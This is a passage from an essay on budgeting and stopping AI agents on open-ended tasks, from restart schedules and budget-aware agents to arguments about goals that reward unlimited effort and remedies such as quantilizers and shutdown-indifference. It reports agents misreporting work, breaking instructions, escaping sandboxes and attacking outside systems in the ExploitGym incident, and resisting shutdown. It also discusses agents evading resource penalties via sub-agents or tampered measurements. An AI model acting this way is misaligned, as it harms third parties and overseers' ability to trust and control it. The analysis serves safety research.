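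In the usual version, shorter programs get more time: a program of ℓ bits gets a 2^(−ℓ) share, so the search takes up to 2^ℓ times as long as the program would alone. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that this factor can be "astronomically large". If the right program has 100 bits and would finish in a microsecond, the search could take 40 quadrillion years. The paper's remedy, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to learn from earlier tasks. A solver that can reuse parts of old solutions needs fewer bits to describe a new one. If that cuts the description to 20 bits, the search takes about a second.

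An agent can apply the idea to approaches instead of programs. If it gives three ways of proving a lemma 50%, 30% and 20% of its turns, the third takes at most five times as long as it would alone. A poor split therefore slows the agent down but doesn't stop it from finding the solution, unless the right approach gets no turns.

### When the agent remembers

Luby's guarantee requires each run to be a fresh draw from the same distribution. An agent that keeps its notes and files between attempts doesn't meet that condition. It may use the notes to avoid repeating a dead end, or it may carry over the wrong idea that the restart was meant to escape. A developer could hedge by starting some runs without the notes.

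Deleting the notes doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because every run still uses the same model. A model that solves 10% of tasks may have a 10% chance on every attempt at any task, or it may always solve the same 10% and never the rest. In the second case, restarting on the tasks it fails is useless.

Levin's search also needs a fast and reliable check for a solution. If the check has a flaw, the search will tend to find the shortest answer that exploits it, since short programs get the most time. For Karazoupis's altered Goldbach statement, that answer would be the pair 3 and 3.

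None of these schedules includes a point at which to abandon the task. Each guarantee compares the total time with the time a successful search would have taken. If the task is impossible, there is no such time, and the schedule continues forever. Under doubling, the total time also grows faster with each failed attempt. Someone still has to decide when to stop, either by weighing the next budget against its likely return, as in the stopping rule, or on other grounds.

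### Agents that can see their budget

A schedule fixes how much an agent may spend, but the agent still has to use the allowance well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied this with agents that answer hard questions by searching and reading the web. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. The baseline was a standard agent with the same limits but no such note. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, the results were:

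| Agent | Limit on calls per tool | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The standard agent stopped too early. It was allowed 100 searches but used about 14 on average, ending when it concluded that it had the answer or was stuck. With the same limit, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp by one to two percentage points for each of the three models tested.

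A fuller system, BATS, adds a plan and a check on each proposed answer. After the check, BATS accepts the answer, pursues the same approach further or switches to another, depending partly on the remaining budget. BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 24.6% with the same limit of 100. A version that stopped at its first accepted answer scored 18.7%, so roughly half of the gain came from spending the rest of the budget. BATS also gives later attempts a summary of why earlier ones failed, so its attempts are not independent in Luby's sense. Every question had a known answer, so these results don't show whether an agent that sees its budget would stop when there is nothing to find.

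In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found that small models need more than being told their budget. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python over many turns. The prompt gave the total and remaining budget at every turn. With a budget of 36 turns and no further training, the larger model solved 37% of the tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%.

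The researchers then trained the models with eleven reward rules. Rewarding success alone improved the results, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets. The better of the rules that penalised going over budget improved both success within budget and compliance, even at budgets not used in training. The next table compares four of the rules across eight experiments, which included a second, simpler environment.

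| Rule | Treatment of a run that exceeds its budget | Average gap to the best rule at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | The software cuts it off | 7.6 points |
| Gate-Neg | It may finish but scores −1, less than an ordinary failure | 6.0 points |
| Gate | It may finish but scores 0 | 3.3 points |
| Dual | It loses points for overspending, more if overspending is frequent or large | 2.9 points |

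The models learned less when runs were cut off at the limit than when they could finish without credit. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, but its agents solved somewhat fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. The trained agents also used turns more efficiently when turns were scarce. Under three of the rules, they made nearly 1.9 tool calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5 with a budget of 32, while agents trained on success alone made about one at every budget.

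Which actions count as spending also matters. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks remaining tool calls and output tokens separately, and deducts a tool call only if it succeeds. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool would therefore never exhaust its tool budget, and only the token budget would stop it. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls was in a similar position.

### Asking an agent how much it still needs

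An agent that sees its budget might also forecast whether it will be enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own run up to each successive turn and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more budget the run would need or to answer "impossible". That answer meant that the run would not succeed within its budget, a much weaker claim than that nobody could do the task.

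In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their judgments changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

If the software had stopped each run at the first "impossible" verdict, it would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but the overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious about stopping. It flagged only 62 of its 169 failed runs, and wrongly returned "impossible" at 2.2% of the points it judged in successful runs. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for a verdict at every turn, which could be considerable in a long run.

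Training helped within a task but transferred poorly to others. After supervised training on the puzzle Sokoban, a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Without supervised training first, reinforcement learning produced a model that either answered "impossible" to everything or gave invalid output. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another, so a forecaster trained on software repairs may be of little use for open conjectures.

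### Staged budgets

Under a staged budget, the agent gets a small allowance and works until the allowance runs out. The agent then reports what it has ruled out, what it has learned and what it would do with more. A person or a separate judge reads the report and decides whether to approve another stage, change the approach, supply something missing or end the run.

With a first grant of 20 calls, the accounting agent would have had to report its failed formatting tool after spending about $66.

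Doubling each grant suits staged budgets if the agent keeps its work from one grant to the next. Ten grants of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 hours total 1,023 hours, with nine decisions in between. Four-hour grants would need 255 decisions to cover the same time. Each new request is for about as many hours as the project has already used, so the reviewer has the simple task of deciding whether to roughly double the total.

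Fewer reviews also limit the damage from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly stopped a good run at 2.2% of reviews, and its mistakes were independent, nine reviews would end 18% of good runs and 255 reviews would end almost all of them. Real mistakes are probably correlated, so the second figure is too pessimistic, but frequent reviews by an unreliable judge are still a bad idea. The disadvantage of doubling is that wrongly extending a bad run late in the schedule wastes a lot of time, because the tenth grant alone is 512 hours.

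A review is worth doing only if the report could change the decision. Reports from a Goldbach search rarely could, since each one only extends the range of numbers checked. The reviewer can still end the search because it isn't worth the money, but Claude Code's judge can't return that verdict.

### Reports that overstate progress

When an agent's next grant depends on its report, the agent could get more by exaggerating. The models in *BAGEN* were too optimistic even though their answers did not affect what they received. If developers trained agents to finish tasks in stages, training could reward reports that won another grant, whether or not they were accurate. This is conjecture rather than an experimental finding, but models already misreport their work in other settings. Claude Opus 5, for example, described an analysis it had never carried out.

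The reviewer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own summary. For a proof, that could be the lemmas that Lean has accepted since the last stage, with an explanation of how each one would help. The explanation is needed because an agent can produce correct but useless lemmas indefinitely. For a range check, the reviewer can rerun a random sample of blocks. If the agent skipped 10% of the blocks and filled in plausible results, rerunning 20 blocks has an 88% chance of catching at least one fabricated result. If it skipped 1%, the chance is only 18%, so a small sample protects only against large fabrications.

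Before each stage, a reviewer can also ask the agent to predict what the grant will produce and to say what result would count against the approach. If the agent promised a lemma within four hours in its first report and promises the same lemma in its second, even a reviewer who doesn't understand the mathematics can see that the work is behind schedule. Counting a well-documented dead end as a good result also helps, because otherwise the agent's best way to look successful is to propose another approach.

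### A Goldbach task that ends

The other way to avoid an endless run is to rewrite the task so that it always ends. For example, an agent asked to "find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture" may search forever, so the user can instead ask it to "check every even number in this range and report."

The range should start at 4 × 10¹⁸, where Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) stopped in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*. *Empirical Verification of Goldbach’s Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025) reports checks up to 6 × 10¹⁸ without an exception. But its abstract doesn't claim that the checks covered every even number, and they relied on probabilistic primality tests, which can occasionally accept a number that isn't prime. In *GoldbachGPU*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) still gave 4 × 10¹⁸ as the state of the art.

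An agent told to start from 4 would only repeat this work. At a billion whole numbers a second, it would take about 127 years to reach 4 × 10¹⁸. If it skipped the odd numbers and checked a billion even ones a second, it would still take 63 years. A billion even numbers a second is realistic, since Llorente-Saguer's program reached that speed on four H100s, a type of data-centre processor, though only for numbers up to 10¹¹. The original project spread the work over many machines and used the equivalent of about 782 years on a single processor core, according to its web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*.

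A better task is to check every even number from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁸ + 10¹³, report any exception at once and stop at the end. The project's program took about 48 minutes on one core for every 10¹² whole numbers near 10¹⁸, so this task should take roughly eight hours. The user knows in advance about how long it will run and gets a definite answer.

The answer is also of little use, because the check extends the verified range by only 0.00025% and almost everyone would expect it to find no exception. Rechecking old results may be more useful, since the project double-checked only about 15% of the 4 million intervals in its range. An agent could recheck one of the others in under an hour. Finite checks like these can also support other work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used theirs to show that every odd number above 5 and up to 8.37 × 10²⁶ is the sum of three primes.

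Users can rewrite a proof task in the same way. "Prove this conjecture" becomes "spend four hours on each of these three approaches, submit every lemma that Lean accepts, and identify the first step you could not prove". The agent can complete that task whether the conjecture is true, false or independent of the axioms. Rewriting the task doesn't solve the original problem, though, so the user has to decide whether the smaller result is worth having.

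### Four outcomes for the final report

A run that ends without success needs an accurate label. Four outcomes are enough to keep the important cases apart:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the report has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The claim is true, and something other than the agent has checked the argument | The proof or the complete record of a finite check, with the exact claim in plain words |
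| Refuted | The claim is false, and someone else can confirm it | A counterexample or a proof of the opposite |
| Blocked | The agent cannot continue until someone supplies or permits something | What is missing, who could provide it and what the agent tried |
| Not settled within budget | The money or time ran out and none of the others applies | The ranges and approaches covered, the cost, and the best next step with its price |

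The labels only work if the report first states the claim each one applies to. The range task involves two claims. If the agent checks the whole range without finding an exception, "every even number in this range is the sum of two primes" is proved, but Goldbach's conjecture is not settled within budget. A single status of "complete" would hide this difference.

Writing out the claim also makes an "impossible" label unnecessary. A request for two odd numbers with an odd sum ends as "refuted", because the claim is that such a pair exists. If someone asks for a proof from particular axioms and the agent shows that the conjecture is independent of them, the claim that such a proof exists is refuted, though the conjecture may still be true. A missing password counts as a block. If a judge only suspects that an open conjecture has no proof, the task ends as "not settled within budget", with the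 suspicion recorded as a comment.

A "proved" result requires checking the statement as well as the proof. Testing Karazoupis's altered version of the Goldbach conjecture at 20 exposed the flaw, because 3 and 3 do not add up to 20. Checking a few small cases like this takes almost no effort.

When the budget runs out, the software should record the result as "not settled within budget" by default, because an agent that has lost access can't write a report. It should also reserve part of the last allotment for the write-up.

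### Where the arbitrary number goes

Each of these designs replaces the choice of a cutoff with another choice, although part of their appeal is that they seem to avoid an arbitrary one. The stopping rule needs a value for success and an initial probability that success is possible. Levin's search needs a prior, which gives each program or approach a share of effort. Doubling needs a first budget and a growth factor. A staged budget relies on a reviewer, and a rewritten task needs a range.

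Getting some of these choices wrong does less harm than setting a bad cutoff. A cutoff of 20 turns loses the whole result if the task needs 21. Doubling from 5 turns instead of 1 still succeeds, and uses less than four times the turns needed, provided the task needs at least 5. An approach that gets 10% of the time when it should have had half takes up to ten times as long as it would alone, instead of twice as long, but it still finishes. Under the stopping rule, a tenfold error in the price moved the deadline in the earlier example by about a day.

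The choice of range does not tolerate error in the same way. A range can end so far short of the first known exception that doubling it would make no difference, as happened with the estimate li(x). A reviewer can be just as wrong, and one who judged the Navier-Stokes work by the historical record would have been. But a reviewer can respond to a new lemma or a broken tool, and must give a reason that others can dispute.

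For a cheap task, a plain cutoff may be the best design. If the whole run costs $2, the time a person spends reading even one report costs more than the report could save. A user who has $500 for a search also has a good reason to set the cutoff at $500, even though that number is unrelated to how hard the conjecture is.

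## Goals that reward unlimited effort, and goals that do not

An agent whose goal always rewards more effort has a reason to work around budgets and cutoffs, which limit it from outside. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that people credit to Marvin Minsky, in which someone tells a powerful machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis. More computers would improve its chances, so it converts more and more of the Earth into computers, even though this harms everyone who lives there.

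### Where the story comes from

The credit to Minsky is based on the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which says, without giving a date, that he "once suggested" the idea. One of Minsky's doctoral students later recalled a similar remark from about 1990, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

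Minsky (1984) raised the general worry, without mentioning the Riemann hypothesis, in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He warned that if programs pursue goals and make themselves more powerful by learning, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to place their goals ahead of ours.

The name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" goes back at least to June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described an AI that turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Yudkowsky introduced it as a variant of one of the failures people asked about most, so the idea was probably already circulating. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), whose first version also dates from 2001, describes a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve an unnamed mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. Bostrom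 roughly ranked the most likely ways for humanity to die out suddenly, and placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Both trace the disaster to the mistake of giving a machine, as its final goal, something that people want only as a means. A mathematician wants a proof in order to publish it, use it or understand something, and each of those reasons limits what the proof is worth, but a machine with only the bare goal has no such limit. Yudkowsky wrote that the bare goal leaves out the fact that a solution needs someone to report it to, and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. He thought building such a machine would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". An AI with better goals could still cause the same disaster by failing to foresee the effects of its plan, but Yudkowsky argued that if such mistakes were a serious problem, harmless versions would show up in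 the laboratory first.

### Why a tiny doubt is enough

Suppose an agent values only the probability that its task is done, and one more computer would raise that probability from p to p + d. If taking the computer has no downside by the agent's own measure, taking it is better than leaving it whenever d is above zero. This holds whether p is 10% or 99.9999%, so the agent never has enough computers.

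Success doesn't end the process, because the agent can't be certain that it has succeeded. By Bayes' rule, a finite amount of evidence multiplies the odds of success by a finite factor, which can raise them from a thousand to one to a trillion to one but can't make them infinite. Even after Lean accepts a proof, the checker might have a bug, or the formal statement might differ from the original claim, as in Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture.

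Rechecking can't make a wrong proof right. It helps only because the agent might find a mistake and repair it. If the chance of a mistake is e, a check finds an existing mistake with probability f, and the agent can then repair it with probability r, the check raises the chance of success by

e × f × r.

Suppose e is one in a million, f is 0.9 and r is 0.5. The first check adds 0.00000045 to the chance of success. If it finds nothing, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in ten million, and a second, independent check adds about a tenth as much. Each further check adds less, but still more than stopping, which adds nothing. If the old checks might all miss the same kind of mistake, the agent also has a reason to build a new kind of checker, perhaps on many more computers.

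A modest goal can also reward unlimited effort. *Superintelligence 12*, notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that only wants to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, the agent always gains more from becoming more certain that there are ten than from stopping. Asking for exactly ten prevents it from making extra paperclips, but it can still recount the ten.

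In 2001 Yudkowsky considered goals that cannot be undone once fulfilled, and concluded that the agent's survival would serve no purpose after success. Proving a theorem seems to be such a goal, since a theorem stays proved. The two arguments are compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing a goal that has in fact been fulfilled, whereas an agent has to act on its belief about whether it has fulfilled the goal.

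A real program could become certain by accident. Computers usually store probabilities in a 64-bit format that can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so a program that used this format would eventually round its probability to exactly 1. A designer who relied on this would be relying on a rounding error that wouldn't occur if the program stored odds instead of probabilities.

The argument also holds only if the agent can obtain the resources and gives no weight to anything they displace. Most proposed remedies change what the agent values or how it chooses.

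### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, and called this satisficing. An agent could do the same by accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success.

A threshold like this prevents endless rechecking if the agent also applies it to the decision to continue. Once Lean has accepted the proof, the chance of success is above 95% and the agent can stop. But the threshold doesn't restrict which plan the agent picks to reach it. Bostrom objects in *Superintelligence* that the first plan the agent thinks of might be to do everything possible to maximise the chance of success. That plan clears 95%, so the agent would adopt it without considering others.

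Stuart Armstrong made a related objection in his 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If an agent can rewrite itself or build other agents, one easy way to reach a target is to create a maximiser with the same goal. The maximiser will do at least as well on that goal as the satisficer would have, and creating it may take less work than finding a detailed plan. Armstrong's argument shows that the threshold gives a satisficer no reason to avoid this route, but it doesn't prove that a satisficer would choose it.

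For open conjectures, a more immediate problem is that the threshold may be impossible to meet. If a conjecture has a 30% chance of being provable, no plan for proving it can have a 95% chance of success. A satisficer would then either search forever for an acceptable plan or need a rule for what to do when none exists. If the rule is to use the best plan available, the agent becomes a maximiser on the tasks where a reason to stop matters most.

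### Charging for resources

The expected-value stopping rule charges the agent for each hour of work, and a designer could also charge it for each computer it uses. Suppose a proof is worth $1 million, one computer gives a 50% chance of finding it, and each tenfold increase in the number of computers halves the chance of failure.

| Computers | Chance of success | Value added by the last increase | Cost of the last increase at $100 a computer |
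|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | $250,000 | $900 |
| 100 | 87.5% | $125,000 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 | 93.8% | $62,500 | $90,000 |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | $31,250 | $900,000 |

Without a price, the agent would always choose the next row. If each computer costs $100, it stops at 100 computers. Even a tiny price ends the rechecking. In the earlier example, the first check is worth 45 cents and the second less than 5, so if each check costs 10 cents, the agent does one and stops.

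The remedy works only for resources that the designer has priced. Suppose the designer charges the agent for rented computers, and the agent discovers a million badly protected computers that belong to other people. Using them would raise its chance of success from 87.5% to 99.2%, which is worth about $117,000, and the agent would be charged nothing. The price on rented computers makes the stolen ones relatively more attractive. A designer could also easily forget to price more ordinary resources, such as the servers that the DN42 agent rented or the time of people who have to answer an agent's messages.

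Several proposals try to avoid listing every resource. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences if the number was large. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed capping the energy used by the agent and everything under its control. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed penalizing an agent for any change in its ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. A million captured computers would be useful for almost any goal, so the penalty would be high even if nobody had thought to list computers as a resource.

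These broader penalties depend on what the designer counts as part of the agent. Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to gather power, leaving its own abilities almost unchanged. The agent also has an incentive to interfere with whatever measures the penalty, since a false low reading benefits it as much as a real reduction.

### Discounts and deadlines

An agent that values a proof less the longer it takes has little reason to spend decades building infrastructure. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among the ways to make such investments less attractive than working directly on the problem.

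But discounting also rewards speed, and more computers often make a search faster. Suppose a search needs 1,000 computer-hours and the value of its result falls by about 1% an hour. With 10 computers, the search takes 100 hours and the result keeps 37% of its value. With 100 computers it keeps 90%, and with 1,000 it keeps 99%. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to take 1,000 computers immediately, whereas without discounting it would have no preference among the three options, provided the computers were free.

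The discount does rule out slow plans. If the agent first had to spend two months building a computing centre, the result would keep less than a millionth of its value. So discounting works best when fast ways of getting resources are blocked or penalized. If the agent can get many computers in minutes, a steeper discount makes the problem worse.

A fixed deadline has a similar effect before it passes and a better one afterwards. If the goal is to have a proof by noon on Friday, nothing the agent does on Friday afternoon can change whether it succeeded, so rechecking is useless. The agent could still doubt its clock. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that noon hasn't come yet, and nothing penalizes effort, it has a tiny reason to keep working. Even a very small penalty for effort would outweigh that reason.

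### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how far it searches for the best plan. It starts from a reference distribution, such as the plans that human mathematicians would come up with. It ranks those plans by expected performance, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how common it is in the reference distribution.

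Suppose the reference distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans. One involves taking over other people's computers and would cause $10 million of damage, while the rest are harmless. A plan picked at random causes $1,000 of damage on average. If the harmful plan also looks most likely to work, a maximiser always picks it. With q at 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans that look most likely to work, so it has a 1% chance of picking the harmful one, and the expected damage is $100,000.

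That is 100 times the reference figure, and it can't be higher. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference behaviour.

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or how to measure it. If human plans rarely cause it, the quantilizer's plans rarely will either. The bound also limits effort, because the quantilizer picks from plans that people might have made, and people give up. If mathematicians would spend $5,000 on such a problem on average, a quantilizer with q at 1% would spend at most $500,000 on average.

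The bound limits success in the same way, which matters for problems that no one has solved. If one human plan in a billion would lead to a proof, the quantilizer has a 10% chance of choosing such a plan only if q is one in 100 million. The guarantee then allows 100 million times the reference harm, which may be no protection. Quantilizers suit tasks that a good human attempt would sometimes solve, such as finding a bug in a program.

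The designer also has to apply the method to whole plans rather than single steps. If the agent picks each of ten successive steps from the top 10% of human choices, the factor multiplying expected harm can reach 10¹⁰ for the whole sequence. And if the reference behaviour is itself dangerous, a limit of 100 times its expected harm does not make the agent safe.

### Goals limited in scope

In later essays on what he called task-directed AI, Yudkowsky proposed giving a system only goals that it can achieve in a bounded region, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Spend four hours on each of three approaches and report the results" is such a goal, unlike "settle the conjecture".

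Narrowing the goal isn't enough if the agent still wants to be certain it has succeeded. An agent that valued only the probability of having delivered a report could keep checking that the user had received it. The limit on effort has to cover this checking and every subgoal the agent sets. Otherwise, an agent with a four-hour limit on its search for a proof might tell a sub-agent to "make sure this lemma is correct" without giving it a limit.

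A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought it would be enough to add what people leave unsaid, by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that if the AI couldn't understand the second part, there would be no reason to expect it to understand "make 10 paperclips" either. Bostrom's reply to this kind of argument is that an AI may understand what people meant and still not have it as a goal.

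A current language model will understand the commenter's instruction if it is written in English, which looked much harder to achieve in 2014. But the model may not follow it, since agents in ImpossibleBench often broke explicit instructions.

Yudkowsky's original remedy was to keep the task as a means to another goal. An agent that looks for a proof because a user asked for one, and that also cares about the user's other interests, has a reason to stop when more searching would harm those interests more than the proof would help the user. In principle, this is the most complete remedy, because it supplies limits that the goal of finding a proof lacks. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the designer has to give the agent a good account of everything else the user cares about.

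### No preference about how long the run lasts

An agent that expects to achieve more in a longer run has a reason to prevent people from ending the run. To remove that reason, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

Under Thornley's proposal, an agent has no preference between an eight-hour run with a 30% chance of finding a proof and a sixteen-hour run with a 60% chance, and it would still have none if the longer run's chance rose to 70%. This differs from ordinary indifference, where a slight improvement to one option is enough to make the agent prefer it. Thornley argues that, with a further condition on how the agent handles uncertainty, an agent with no preferences between runs of different lengths would not give up anything to make a longer run more likely, so it would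 have no reason to disable an off switch.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train agents not to favor longer runs. Simple agents moved around small grids and collected coins of different values. Each run ended after a set number of steps unless the agent pressed a button that delayed the end. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to press the button whenever that let them collect more. Under the new method, each agent did a series of short runs in the same grid and got less reward for choosing a run length it had already chosen often. These agents learned to choose between the lengths more or less at random, and they still collected nearly as much as possible within the length they chose.

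The experiment shows that a reward can produce this pattern of choices without making an agent useless. But the grids had only a few possible moves, and an agent that chooses randomly between two run lengths is quite different from a large model that does not protect itself from interruption during a month of research.

The proposal helps with only part of the problem of unlimited effort. It removes a reason to prolong the run, but within a run of any given length the agent still prefers a higher chance of success. If the run will last eight hours, the agent would rather have 10,000 free computers than 100. The proposal also gives the agent no basis for deciding when a search has stopped being worthwhile, so somebody else has to decide that. Because the agent will let that person stop it, the proposal is a useful addition to a penalty for using resources, but it can't adequately replace one.

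### Whether the argument applies to real agents

People have long objected to the thought experiment about a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. This misses the argument, in which the machine's only goal is a proof and it takes over resources to get one. A commenter on the same page made the better objection that sensibly designed minds would balance many goals and settle for good enough, so a machine with a single objective is a poor guide to the systems people will build.

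The behavior of agents in 2026 supports that objection in one respect. They don't calculate the probability of success and take every action that raises it. On open problems, they often stop too early unless the prompt tells them to keep going. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the task in the thought experiment, using computers that Anthropic already had, and nothing like the catastrophe happened.

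The proof is weaker evidence than it seems. The argument predicts the most trouble when an agent has used up its permitted means without reaching its goal, but this agent succeeded, with an expert directing the work. The run also doesn't test the claim about endless rechecking, since people could end it once Lean had accepted the proof. And the thought experiment is about a machine that can take what it wants despite human opposition, and nobody claims Claude can do that.

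Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the result. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He argued that the methods behind the proof should also work on anything that can be tested, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the process could get there. On this view, the proof is evidence of how capable the systems are becoming, but little evidence of what a more capable one would do with a goal it couldn't reach.

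An incident at OpenAI comes closer to testing that. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated ExploitGym, an OpenAI evaluation in which some tasks had turned out to be impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Hundreds broke out of their isolated environments and compromised outside cloud systems to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck by how general some of the agents' aims were. For example, they had worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might be useful to the group.

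This is the pattern the thought experiment describes, on a far smaller scale. The agents could not reach their goal by permitted means, so they took resources without permission or payment. This doesn't show that they were maximisers, because training that rewards workarounds could produce the same behaviour, as Anthropic found with models that learned to guess passwords. The difference hardly matters to the owner of a compromised server, but it affects how a designer should fix the problem. A better-specified goal would help with a true maximiser, while agents that picked up bad habits in training need different training.

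In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down during a task. Critics reply that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.
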